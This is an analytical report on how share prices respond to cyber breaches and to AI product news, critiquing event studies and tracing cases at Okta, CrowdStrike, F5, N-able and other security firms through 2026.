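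The three-day loss is about a seventh of the two-day loss that Cavusoglu and colleagues found. It isn't clear whether shares recover afterwards. The 21-day average has a typical error of about 0.33 percentage points, so it fits a full recovery and a lasting loss of 0.3% equally well. Losses were larger when the attack was severe, when well-known media covered it and when the firm hadn't been attacked before.

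Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali also put the loss on the day of the news at $309 million per firm. That is 0.15% of the average market value in their sample, $206 billion. But a few very large firms, the largest worth over $2.3 trillion, pull that average far above the value of a typical firm.

### The 54 filings under Item 1.05

Since December 18, 2023, listed US companies have had to report material cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, though the rule allows some delays, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* explains.

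Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected 54 of these filings from 36 companies, up to November 2025. The study measures how much each share price changed between the close on the day before the filing and the close five trading days after it. The average change was −3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

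t = 3.07 / (9.36 / √54) = 3.07 / 1.274 = 2.41.

If these filings had no effect on average, a fall this large would occur only about 1% of the time. But results vary widely between companies. The average is only 0.33 standard deviations below zero, so if returns followed a normal distribution, about 37% of the shares, or 20 of the 54, would rise. Many of those companies would have had other good news or a good week in the market.

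Block didn't adjust the price changes for the market, but that probably didn't create the result. In a market rising by 20% a year, shares gain about 0.4% in six trading days, so adjusting for it would make the average loss slightly larger. The adjustment matters more for single companies.

A bigger problem is that Block treated every filing as a separate incident, although twelve companies filed twice and three filed three times. Some of the repeat filings were probably updates on earlier incidents. UnitedHealth, for example, is unlikely to have had three unrelated material incidents in under two years. If there were only 36 independent incidents, with the same average and spread, the t-statistic would fall to 3.07 / (9.36 / √36) = 1.97, at the edge of statistical significance.

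Technology firms lost 2.88% and other firms 3.25%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. But with only 13 filings from technology firms, the test couldn't have detected a gap smaller than roughly four or five percentage points.

The difference by size was much larger. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%, so small companies account for the whole average loss. However, Block seems to have sorted companies by their market value when the data were collected rather than before the breach. A company could therefore be in the small group only because its shares collapsed after its filing, which would exaggerate the difference.

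### What better methods change

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, revises the paper by Celeny and colleagues discussed earlier for its statistical corrections. The Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus funded the work. The researchers used keywords, a language model and manual checks to narrow 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime down to 167 incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022. They predicted each share's normal return from the market's return, the gap between small and large firms' returns, and the gap between the returns of cheap and expensive shares.

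The average loss over three days was between 0.7% and 0.9%, similar to what earlier studies found. The corrections change only how certain that estimate is. The figures below are for the 126 incidents on which every test could be run, where the average loss was 0.84%.

| Test | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| No correction | −2.58 |
| Corrected for shares moving together | −2.10 |
| Also corrected for extra volatility around the news | −1.23 |

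The correction for shares moving together divides the t-statistic by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. Here r is only 0.012, so with 48 firms the divisor is about 1.25. This correction is probably too strict, because the formula suits many firms reacting to one event, and these incidents are spread over almost nine years. Without it, the final t-statistic would be about −1.5, which is still not significant. The correction for extra volatility matters more and is easier to defend, since a breach makes a share price swing in both directions.

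A t-statistic of −1.23 implies a 95% range of roughly a 2.2% loss to a 0.5% gain, which just includes the 2.1% loss that Cavusoglu and colleagues found. With the better methods, 126 incidents are too few to tell a moderate average loss from none, so the result doesn't show that breaches are harmless.

Data breaches were the only type of incident with a significant loss, about 1.3%, which fits the 2003 finding about confidential data. But Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 69% chance that at least one passed the 10% threshold they used for the weaker of their two estimates. The paper doesn't report the full corrections for this result either. The average data breach cost shareholders $1.9 billion and the median one $105 million, so a few very large companies again pull up the average. Healthcare firms lost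 5.2%, which was just short of significant, and ransomware had no significant effect.

The Swiss sample excludes security firms and firms worth less than $300 million. The size cutoff may explain part of the difference between its results and Block's, because Block found the losses among small companies. Cheaper attacks mainly add small victims, so the Swiss study is a poor guide to what those victims would lose.

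### Which breaches get into the data

A share-price study can only cover breaches that a listed company noticed and that became public, so it leaves out most small businesses. Disclosure rules determine which breaches researchers see, and those rules changed during the period Block's sample covers.

According to Debevoise (2025), 26 companies reported incidents under Item 1.05 in its first year, and many of the early filings stated that the incident had no material impact. In May 2024, the SEC told companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01, which is voluntary. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that reported incidents from April 2024 onwards, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

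This change alone could make breaches look more damaging. Suppose shares fall 5% after a material incident and 0.5% after any other. If all 41 companies had reported under Item 1.05, the average fall would have been 2.1%. If only the 15 with material incidents had done so, it would have been 5%. A researcher comparing the periods before and after the change would conclude that investors had become more than twice as worried, though only the way companies reported incidents had changed.

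Goel and Shawky (2014), cited by Ford and colleagues, found that share-price losses from breaches shrank significantly after US breach notification laws took effect. One explanation is that the laws made companies disclose minor breaches they would otherwise have kept quiet, which lowered the average loss. If AI leads to many more small breaches, the average loss could fall in the same way while the total harm rises.

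The filing date may also come after the news. Companies sometimes file because an incident is already public or rumoured, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings. Ford and colleagues cite evidence of insiders selling before breach announcements. In either case, part of the price fall happens before the researcher starts measuring. Companies also add details later. River Financial reported an incident on June 25, 2026, and amended the filing three times, so no single date marks when investors learned how bad it was.

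The data are growing slowly. By mid-June 2026, edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures* listed 71 incidents at 48 companies. It links amendments to the original filings, which would help with the double counting in Block's sample, and adjusts returns for the market and the industry. Of these share-price samples, only Block's reaches the period when attackers used AI agents, and it doesn't separate incidents by whether AI played a part.

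### Costs that share prices may miss

Even a perfect event study might not detect the cost of a typical breach. Romanosky (2016), cited by Maréchal and colleagues, analyzed over 12,000 cyber incidents and found an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000. For a company worth $10 billion, $6 million is 0.06% of its value. In the sample of 776 incidents, abnormal returns over three days had a standard deviation of 3.8%. Detecting an average effect of 0.06% against that much variation would take about 16,000 breaches. For companies worth $500 million, the same loss is 1.2% of their value, and about 40 breaches at such companies would be enough if their shares were no more volatile.

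Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, looked at company accounts instead. They matched 338 breached US companies with unbreached companies of similar profitability in the same industry, and compared the two groups' accounts from four quarters before the incident to four quarters after. The breached companies' operating costs and investment rose and stayed higher, their debts and other liabilities grew, and their earnings fell. The researchers controlled for the breached companies being somewhat larger to begin with.

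Companies' spending after attacks may be better evidence for the demand effect than share prices are. After data breaches, companies borrowed and invested to repair and upgrade their systems, and some of that money presumably went to security firms. After ransomware attacks, earnings fell but companies made no comparable investment. If cheaper attacks mostly bring more ransomware, victims may spend less on upgrades than security firms hope. The demand effect also depends on whether other companies spend more after seeing their competitors breached, which the study can't show.

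The D&O Diary (2026), a publication on directors' legal liability, describes a longer-term study by ISS STOXX of 176 incidents at large and small US companies between 2022 and 2024. The breached companies did about 5% worse than the market on average over the three-year period. But an ordinary share can easily drift 30% a year from the market for unrelated reasons. Over three years, the average for 176 such shares would typically be off by about 4 points, so a gap of 5% could well be chance. More than half of the incidents were in finance and healthcare, so the gap may also reflect how those industries did.

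### Breaches that never happened

Two employees of the security company LevelBlue warned in February 2026 that criminals were announcing breaches that hadn't happened and reusing old stolen data as proof. They thought the criminals might be trying to move share prices (Thaler, 2026, *LevelBlue's Ackerman and Kapur warn of stock manipulation*). A criminal who had bet on a fall in the share price could profit without breaking into anything.

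The studies suggest that betting against a breached company's shares would usually earn little. If shares fell by the 0.30% that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali measured after reported attacks, a $1 million bet would earn $3,000 before costs. Ordinary share movements would often turn the bet into a loss, and the broker would have a record of the trade. Small companies' shares may fall further, but regulators would more easily notice a large bet against one. LevelBlue's warning therefore describes a possible motive, and criminals have other reasons to exaggerate.

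One way to profit from a breach is to sell the data. Recorded Future's *Hacking the Media* describes someone who claimed to have stolen data from 6 million users of Oracle's cloud service. Researchers showed that most of it was old, invented or recycled, and the asking price fell from $65,000 to $11,000 in three weeks.

A false breach claim costs the company money because it has to investigate before it can deny the claim, and incident-response firms earn fees for that work even if there was no breach. False claims can also distort share-price studies by mixing investors' reactions to real breaches with their reactions to rumours. Ford and colleagues left out allegations that companies immediately denied, and Maréchal and colleagues checked their final headlines by hand. Such checks will matter more as false claims become more common.

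## Breaches at listed security firms and their share prices

Most of the firms in share-price studies of breaches buy security products rather than sell them. When attackers breach a firm that sells them, its customers also have to worry that the product they rely on may no longer be safe. Cheaper attacks could therefore help the security industry as a whole while hurting the security firms that attackers breach.

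Three kinds of event can lower a security firm's share price. An intruder can get into the firm's own systems, as happened at Okta. Attackers can exploit a flaw in a product its customers run, even if the firm's own network is untouched. Or the firm can cause the damage itself, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024 with a faulty update.

Some cases fit more than one description. The hackers who got into SolarWinds in 2020 used its software updates to reach its customers. The intruders at F5 stole information about undisclosed flaws in its products.

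### Five falls

SolarWinds sells network-management software rather than security products, but many later discussions of vendor breaches start with it. Russian-linked hackers put a backdoor into its updates, and about 18,000 organisations installed it. Accounts differ on how far its shares fell in December 2020. Breached.company's *A $2 Billion Warning Shot* reports that they fell 22–23% and then 40% within a week, but also that the company's market value fell 23% that week. The Morningstar analyst Khan wrote in *Okta* that the shares lost almost half their value during the month.

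Around March 21, 2022, hackers posted screenshots from inside Okta, which sells login software. Its chief executive replied that a supplier had contained the incident in January. Okta's shares fell 1.8% the next day, to $166.43, according to the law firm Glancy Law. After trading closed, Okta said the incident might have affected about 2.5% of its customers. Satter (2022) reported that the shares then fell 10.74% the next day, their worst day since 2018, and that the broker Raymond James downgraded them, partly because of how Okta had handled the incident. The shares lost 12.3% over the two days.

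In October 2023, hackers broke into Okta's customer-support system. Verdict reported that Okta notified about 200 of its 18,000 corporate customers and that its shares fell 9% over a week. Breached.company reported a fall of 8.1% on the day of the announcement, and MarketBeat reported a fall of more than 20% "in days". The 8.1% and 20% figures could both be right, but the 9% and 20% figures are compatible only if they cover different days.

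A CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines on July 19, 2024. YCharts' *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (CRWD)* lists closing share prices of $343.05 on July 18, $304.96 on July 19 and $263.91 on the next trading day. The shares fell more on the second day than on the first, probably because investors learned over the weekend how much damage the update had done.

F5 makes equipment that directs and filters internet traffic. In October 2025, it disclosed that state-backed hackers had gained long-term access to its systems, reportedly for at least 12 months, and had stolen part of its source code. Its shares fell 10–12%, a loss of nearly $2 billion in market value, according to Breached.company.

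| Case | First day | First week | Other news nearby | Back to the earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | −22% to −23% | −23% or −40% | FireEye's breach, days earlier | Not by 2023 |
| Okta, March 2022 | −10.7% after the fuller disclosure | −12.3% in two days | Broker's downgrade | After October 2025 |
| Okta, October 2023 | −8.1% | −9%, or over −20% | Customers said they had warned Okta | Almost, by the end of 2023 |
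| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | −11.1% | −25.9% | A 9% fall in the three days before | By January 2025 |
| F5, October 2025 | −10% to −12% | Not reported | Quarterly results two weeks later | By June 2026 |

None of these figures is adjusted for market movements, and all except CrowdStrike's cover whichever days the source report used. CrowdStrike's shares had already dropped from $377.37 to $343.05 in the three trading days before the update that caused its outage.

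Day and Booker (2024), in *Market Reactions to Cybersecurity Incidents*, tested Okta's 2022 breach and SolarWinds individually against the Dow Jones index. They report t-statistics of −73.5 and −94.8, which can't be right. Okta's shares fell 12.3% over two days, which would give a t-statistic of −73.5 only if they normally moved by about 0.1% a day. In the autumn of 2025 they typically moved by 1.9% a day, which would give about −4.6. That is still strong evidence that something happened to Okta's shares that week, but it covers only one firm.

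### Cases without a clean price move

FireEye, a security firm known for investigating break-ins, disclosed a breach of its own on December 8, 2020. Five days later, its investigation brought the attack on SolarWinds to light. A one-week window of FireEye's share price after the disclosure therefore covers both bad news about its defences and good news about its investigators. *A Walk Through Historical Correlations Between Security Issues And Stock Prices* (Hernandez, 2021) counts FireEye and SolarWinds as separate incidents, although the same hackers were behind both.

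In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool owned by Salesloft, and copied data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. The victims included the listed security firms Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which disclosed the thefts around the start of September. Okta lost no data in the attack, but its shares fell 3.5% on September 2, according to Stock Analysis' *Okta, Inc. (OKTA)*. By September 8 they were within 0.1% of their price before the fall. Okta's shares moved by at least 3.5% on six of the 50 trading days from August 22 to October 31, so a researcher could easily mistake an ordinary fall of that size at a breached firm for the effect of the breach.

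In the FortiGate campaign, Fortinet's clearest case of 2026, attackers exploited customers' weak passwords and did not breach Fortinet itself. The campaign ended on February 18, two days before Anthropic's code-scanning tool set off a fall in security shares, so nobody could separate the two effects on Fortinet's share price that week.

N-able sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers, so a flaw in its products can expose many small businesses at once. In November 2026, a researcher published more than 30 unpatched flaws in its remote-management product, N-central, and N-able took the hosted version offline on November 9 (Arghire, 2026, *N-able Takes N-central Offline as Researcher Drops Over 30 Zero-Days*). Attacks started soon after the flaws became public. N-able patched the ones that attackers could use without logging in (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Target N-central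 Zero-Days as N-able Rushes Patches*).

A week after taking N-central offline, N-able found an intruder on a server that runs its email filter, Mail Assure. The company said the intruder may have been able to reach stored credentials (Alspach, 2026, *N-able Discloses 'Security Incident' Impacting Cloud Email Security Services*). While investigating, it found and fixed a critical flaw in Mail Assure. *N-able Discloses Critical Mail Assure Vulnerability Found During Breach Investigation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that N-able hadn't said whether the intruder got in through this flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform*). If the intruder used the flaw, the incident was both a breach of the firm and an attack on its product. Such overlaps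 will become more common as firms run more of their products on their own servers.

Other news could also have moved N-able's share price. On November 5, the company reported quarterly earnings above analysts' forecasts (Ryder, 2026, *N-able (NYSE:NABL) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.02 EPS*). The next day, Scotiabank raised its price target from $3.65 to $5.45, which was 11.89% above the previous close (Jones, 2026, *Scotiabank Forecasts Strong Price Appreciation for N-able (NYSE:NABL) Stock*). That implies a close of about $4.87. A window of one trading week from November 9 would just exclude the Mail Assure incident, but a two-week window would include it.

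N-able's shares had their worst recent day on August 10, for reasons unrelated to a breach. They were down 34% by early afternoon, according to FinancialContent's *N-able, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:NABL) Stock Quote*. None of the first-day falls in the table is as large. SueWallSt's *N-able Investigation Notice* (2026), from a law firm looking for shareholders to represent, linked the losses to the company's quarterly results and revenue guidance.

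### Do intrusions hurt more than product flaws?

Investors could reasonably treat product flaws and intrusions differently. Product flaws are routine. After it got early access to Mythos Preview, Palo Alto Networks disclosed about 14 a month, and its shares couldn't fall noticeably for each one. An intrusion is rarer, and it suggests that the firm failed at the job customers pay it to do.

The cases can't settle the question because no intrusion with share-price data has a similar product flaw to compare it with. Fortinet's case coincided with the February sell-off, and there was too much other news around N-able's. Share prices can only be used to compare intrusions with CrowdStrike's own mistake. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11.1% on the first day, about as much as Okta's in 2022 and F5's, and their first-week fall was larger than most accounts give for any other case except SolarWinds.

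A firm's statements about an incident may affect its share price as much as the type of incident does. theCUBE Research called Okta's 2022 hack relatively benign and the reaction to it probably overblown, and blamed a botched communications plan. The timing supports this, since the shares hardly moved when the hackers' screenshots appeared but fell 10.74% after Okta gave a fuller account. That account also contained new information about how many customers were at risk, however, so poor communication can't explain the whole fall. Day and Booker cite a 2022 study by Nikkhah and Grover which found that apologies and compensation steadied share prices after a breach, and worked better when they came quickly.

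The attacker's identity may also affect how far share prices fall. Dark Reading's *How Much Do Cyberattacks Affect Stock Price?* reports that Hernandez found government espionage among the most harmful types of incident, with share prices sometimes falling 17–20%. SolarWinds fits that pattern, but F5's shares initially fell no more than CrowdStrike's, even though F5's intruders were also state-backed.

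### Do rivals gain?

A breach at one security firm could send its customers to competitors and also make investors doubt the whole industry's products. These effects push rivals' share prices in opposite directions, so a transfer of customers might not show up in those prices.

F5's disclosure on October 15, 2025 can appear to have helped or hurt CrowdStrike's shares, depending on the dates compared. From the close on October 14 to the close on October 21, CrowdStrike's shares rose 3.1% and Okta's rose 0.4%, according to the daily prices in Stock Alarm. Measured from the close on October 13, CrowdStrike's shares fell 0.9%, because they had dropped almost 4% on October 14, before the announcement. They had also gained 5.2% on October 8, with no news from F5. CrowdStrike and Okta sell different products from F5, so neither is an obvious alternative for F5's customers.

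Sales figures may be better evidence of a shift between firms. CrowdStrike (2024) reported that annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose 32% to $3.86 billion in the quarter that ended on July 31, 2024, with net new ARR of $218 million. Most of that quarter came before the outage. The company later reported net new ARR of $265 million for August to October 2025, up 73% from a year earlier, which implies about $153 million for the same months of 2024. Net new ARR was therefore about 30% lower in the first full quarter after the outage than in the previous quarter. Some of the drop may be seasonal, and some may come from customers who delayed a purchase or took a discount, so it doesn't necessarily mean that rivals won those sales.

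CrowdStrike's 73% growth started from a low base created by its own mistake, so part of the growth was recovery from the outage. The demand effect can explain at most the rest.

### Do the losses reverse within months?

Breached.company concludes that "the market forgives mistakes, but not breaches", contrasting CrowdStrike, whose shares were above $400 by January 2025, with SolarWinds and Okta. CrowdStrike's recovery was strong. According to Macrotrends' *CrowdStrike*, the shares fell to $218 on August 2, 2024, 36% below their price before the outage, and reached a record close of $514.10 on July 3, 2025.

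But Breached.company was writing about a week after F5's disclosure, and F5's shares have since recovered too. Their 52-week high as of December 2025 was $346, according to Twelve Data, so their price before the breach can't have been higher. They were back to $310.87 by April 17, 2026, according to Stock Alarm's *Historical Prices*, and reached $411.52 on June 1, less than eight months after the disclosure, according to Barchart.

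Okta's October 2023 breach is another counterexample. The shares ended the year at $90.53, just below the year's high of $91.72, according to Macrotrends' *Okta*. About ten weeks after the breach, they were therefore close to or above their pre-breach price.

Okta's shares took much longer to recover after its 2022 breach. They stood at $169.41 before the first fall, $68.33 at the end of 2022 and $91.53 in October 2025. In 2026, they were at $218, according to Google Finance. The breach can explain only a small part of this long slump, because the shares had already lost 42% between their peak of $291.78 in February 2021 and the breach, and rising interest rates pushed down the shares of most fast-growing software companies in 2022.

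The time to recover is a poor measure of how investors judged a breach, because volatile shares often return to an old price by chance. If a share's price wanders randomly with no trend, the chance that it gets back to its earlier level within T years is

2 × (1 − Φ(L / (σ√T))),

where L is the natural logarithm of the old price divided by the new one, σ is the share's yearly volatility and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equibles puts F5's volatility at 41%. At that volatility, a share that has fallen 11% has a 69% chance of touching its old price within six months, even if investors never change their minds about the breach. After a 26% fall, the chance is 30%. Most of the recoveries in the table would therefore be unsurprising even if the original falls had been exactly right.

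F5's shares fell 35% without a new breach. They closed at $469.79 on October 6, 2026, according to Google Finance, and had dropped to about $305 by mid-November, after the company's quarterly results. That took them below their breach-year high again.

A share can also regain its price while investors still see the firm as riskier. According to Day and Booker, a 2020 study by Malliouris and Simpson of 202 severe breaches found that the firms' shares responded more strongly to market falls afterwards. This means b in the event-study formula rises, so a researcher who estimates b from prices before the breach will predict too small a fall on bad market days and blame the breach for the extra fall.

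News about a breach's effects can also emerge after an event study's window closes. F5's Milan-listed shares fell 10.7% on October 28, 2025, after its quarterly results, according to Stock Analysis' *F5, Inc. (BIT:1FFIV)*. That was about as large as the first fall. The results were the first since the disclosure, so investors may have been pricing in lost sales. A one-week event study would have excluded this second fall.

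### Does AI involvement change the reaction?

None of the breaches in the table with share-price data has a known AI attacker, so share-price reactions to AI and other attacks can't be compared. Several of the firms that linked their breaches to AI in the autumn of 2026, such as WorkOS and Chainalysis, are not publicly listed. The labels for AI involvement are also unreliable. If a listed firm had to correct its first account of a breach, as WorkOS did, its shares would already have reacted to the wrong version.

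Share prices might fall less after an AI-assisted breach than after other breaches, because any firm could be next, or more, because attackers could cheaply repeat it. A test would compare the average falls after the two kinds of breach. Block found that share-price changes after breaches in general had a standard deviation of 9.36%. With that spread and ten breaches of each kind, the average falls would have to differ by about 8.8 percentage points to reach statistical significance, which is nearly three times the average fall Block measured.

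News about AI moves security shares even without a breach. On March 27, 2026, amid a leak about Claude Mythos, shares fell 6% at Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike and 7% at Okta, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* (2026). If a firm had disclosed a breach that day, the breach would have looked much worse for shareholders than it was. Listed firms now release so much AI news that periods in which a breach's effect on the share price can be measured separately are becoming rare.

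### How many breaches would be enough

With ten events and Block's 9.36% spread, the average move has to exceed

2.26 × 9.36 / √10 = 6.7%

to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 2.26 is the threshold for a sample of ten. A real average fall of 3%, which would matter to any shareholder, would usually go undetected.

The number of events needed to detect a fall of size d reliably is

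n = (2.8 × 9.36 / d)²,

where 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% level. For d = 3.07%, the average fall in Block's sample, n is 73. There are far fewer well-documented breaches at listed security firms than that, and a researcher who wanted to compare intrusions with product flaws would need 73 several times over.

The five first-day falls in the table average about 13%, well above the 6.7% threshold. But people remember these cases because the shares fell, and incidents that barely moved a share price get no articles about their market impact. Adding five incidents with no price change would bring the average down to 6.3%, just below the threshold.

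In mid-September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm infected some of the software packages CrowdStrike publishes. A few days later, on September 18, CrowdStrike's shares rose 7% between the open and the close (from $468.93 to $502.63), presumably for other reasons. A fair sample of breaches at security firms has to include forgotten incidents like this one, which a list drawn from famous share-price falls would miss.

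### An average fall is not a forecast

Block suggests that investors could try to profit from falls in small companies' share prices by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back at a lower price. The study didn't test whether this would make money.

The average share-price change after a breach was −3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%. If the changes follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between a fall of about 21% and a rise of about 15%. Knowing the average therefore helps only slightly in predicting how one firm's shares will move.

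A trader also can't capture the whole average drop of 3.07%. Block measures it from the close before the filing, but a trader who learns of the breach from the filing can sell only after the price has begun to react. If half the drop is gone by then, and borrowing and trading the shares costs 1%, the expected profit is about 0.5% per trade. By the same formula, it would take about 2,750 filings to show reliably that a profit that small was real. Companies made 54 such filings in about 23 months, so at that rate it would take about a century to collect enough.

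The famous cases look more profitable only because their outcomes are known. Someone who bought CrowdStrike at its close on July 19, 2024, expecting a rebound, would have been down 29% two weeks later and up more than 30% by January. Someone who sold short at that price would have been ahead after two weeks and behind by January. Both could have cited earlier breaches in support, since SolarWinds's shares kept falling while many of the falls in Hernandez's data reversed within two weeks.

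## The fall and recovery of security shares in 2026

News about AI moved shares across the security industry several times in 2026, mostly down in the spring and mostly up after that. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked 13 large listed security firms as a group. The group's shares were down 19.8% for the year at the end of March and 25.6% at their April low. By the end of September they were up 74.0% for the year, compared with 11.6% for the S&P 500.

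CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks account for most of that recovery, contributing 47.4 percentage points of the 64.4% gain that the group still had on November 2. Privette's index starts with the same number of shares in each firm, so firms with higher share prices count for more.

CrowdStrike split its shares four for one in the summer, so a price of $400 in April is equivalent to $100 in August. The prices in the table are the closing prices from Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026), divided by four.

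| Date | News | CrowdStrike's close, adjusted | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Anthropic releases Claude Code Security | $97.15 | almost −8% |
| February 23 | Press coverage of Claude's skill with old business software | $87.58 | −9.9% |
| March 27 | Leak about Claude Mythos | $92.40 | −5.9% |
| April 7 | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | $105.81 | +6.2% |
| April 9 | Software shares fall, reportedly over Mythos Preview | $98.67 | −7.5% |
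| May 15 | No major announcement | $148.52 | +2.4% |

### Claude Code Security

Anthropic announced its code-scanning tool at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday, February 20, and security shares began falling within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The timing is good evidence that the announcement caused that day's fall. Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026) reports that Okta and SailPoint closed down more than 9%, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare about 8%, and Palo Alto Networks 1.5%. By the close on February 24, CrowdStrike was down nearly 17%, Okta 13%, Zscaler 11%, Palo Alto 8.6% and SentinelOne 6%.

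The substitution effect should have hurt firms that sell code scanning. The demand effect should have been close to zero, because a tool for defenders doesn't make attackers more dangerous. But the two firms that fell most on the first day, Okta and SailPoint, sell identity products, which the tool doesn't replace. Some of the most exposed specialists, such as Snyk and Checkmarx, aren't publicly traded, so investors worried about code scanning may have sold shares in listed security firms instead.

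Barclays said the sell-off "seems incongruent" and that the tool didn't compete with any of the companies Barclays covered, which included SailPoint, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto. Madeline Brooks, an analyst at Bank of America, said, much as CSIS did, that the tool can't stop live attacks as the big security platforms do. Brooks added that the platforms collect data from customers' systems that an AI company doesn't have, and saw such tools as adding to the platforms rather than replacing them.

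Both banks judged the tool as it stood, but a share price also depends on profits many years away. Investors could reasonably have treated the tool as a sign that AI companies would later move into detection and alarm handling, as Forrester expects. A 17% drop would be justified if the chance of the firm becoming worthless rose by 17 percentage points, or if the chance of it losing half its value rose by 34 points, but one code scanner is weak evidence for a change that large. CrowdStrike's shares closed at $106.54 on March 5, slightly above their price before the launch, so investors reversed their judgement in nine trading days.

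Other news also affected security shares that month. A fund that tracks the sector had already been falling for weeks, and by February 24 its losing streak had reached seven weeks, the longest since 2015. Zscaler lost 17% in the month to February 17, while the technology sector lost 4%, according to Zacks' *Zscaler (ZS) Stock Dips While Market Gains* (2026).

CrowdStrike's largest one-day fall came on Monday, February 23, when the press was covering another Anthropic product. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), CNBC reported that day on Claude's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still use. Investors who feared that AI would replace software companies in general had two reasons to sell, and we can't tell from CrowdStrike's share price how much each contributed to the fall.

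Palo Alto Networks reported quarterly earnings of $1.03 a share on February 17, above the forecast of $0.94, according to *Palo Alto Networks Inc (PANW)* (2026), which also lists the work of absorbing CyberArk and other acquisitions as a risk. The shares ended January at $176.97, according to StatMuse (2026), and reached their lowest close of the year, $141.67, in late February, according to Equibles' *Palo Alto Networks Inc* (2026). Benzinga's 8.6% fall implies a price of about $155 before Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, so more than half of the decline from the end of January to the low came before that announcement.

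### The Mythos leak and the Glasswing launch

The March 27 leak concerned a more general model than the February tool. 24/7 Wall St. described a fear that a model that could automate threat detection would compete with the products that security platforms charge most for. But a model that is very good at hacking also gives customers a reason to buy protection, which should have pushed share prices up. Okta fell most, by 7%. It had forecast revenue growth of only about 9% for the year, so it had less growth to offset a loss of customers. By April 1, both CrowdStrike and Palo Alto had closed above their pre-leak prices.

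When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, it confirmed that the model existed and withheld it from general release, which strengthened both effects. That day CrowdStrike rose 6.2% and Palo Alto 4.9%, according to Stoculator's *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026). Two days later the sector fell, and reporters attributed the fall to the same announcement.

CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists closing share-price moves for April 9. Zscaler fell most among the security firms, by 11.4%, while CrowdStrike lost 7.5%, SentinelOne 5.4% and Palo Alto 3.9%. The data company Snowflake lost 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, lost 7.9%. Both have growing security businesses, but neither is mainly a security firm, so fear about software in general explains part of the day's losses.

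### Two small event studies

An event study can show how unusual the falls on March 27 and April 9 were. CrowdStrike's daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.7% over the 20 trading days before the leak, and Palo Alto's had one of 2.2% over the 11 days before it. At midday on March 27, the S&P 500 was down about 1% and both shares were already near their closing prices. If b is 1.2, as in the earlier example, the market's fall accounts for about 1.2 percentage points of each share's fall that day. On April 9 the main indexes rose, so a predicted return of zero probably understates the abnormal falls.

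| Date | Share | Actual | Predicted | Abnormal | Divided by typical daily variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | CrowdStrike | −5.9% | −1.2% | −4.7% | −1.7 |
| March 27 | Palo Alto | −6.0% | −1.2% | −4.8% | −2.2 |
| April 9 | CrowdStrike | −7.5% | 0% | −7.5% | −2.8 |
| April 9 | Palo Alto | −3.9% | 0% | −3.9% | −1.8 |

Because so few days are available to estimate the variation, a result is statistically significant only if it is beyond about 2.1 for CrowdStrike or 2.2 for Palo Alto. Only CrowdStrike's fall on April 9 is clearly beyond its threshold. The two firms' shares also move together, so the four rows provide less evidence than four independent results would. CrowdStrike's shares moved at least as much as on March 27 on five other days between February 23 and May 15, so moves that large occurred on about one trading day in ten.

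The April result also depends on the dates compared. From the close on April 6, before the launch, to April 9, CrowdStrike fell only 1.0% and Palo Alto rose 3.1%. By April 10 they were down 4.9% and 3.8%, which is within the normal variation for four days. On April 13 both firms, the two largest, closed slightly above their April 6 prices. Privette calls this period "Bloody Cyber Week" and says it wiped out close to $30 billion in market value.

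Those raw figures make the shares' performance look somewhat better than it was, because the market was rising. A fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, gained 14.3% in April, according to ConvexTrade's *Nasdaq 100 ETF (QQQ) in 2026* (2026).

### What published event studies of AI releases cover

The published studies of AI announcements have better statistics but mostly cover companies outside the security industry. Gong's sample has 31 firms, none of them a specialist security firm. Eight sell services for old computer systems, such as IBM and Accenture, 16 are banks, insurers and payment firms that use such systems, and seven are large software and cloud firms that serve as the benchmark.

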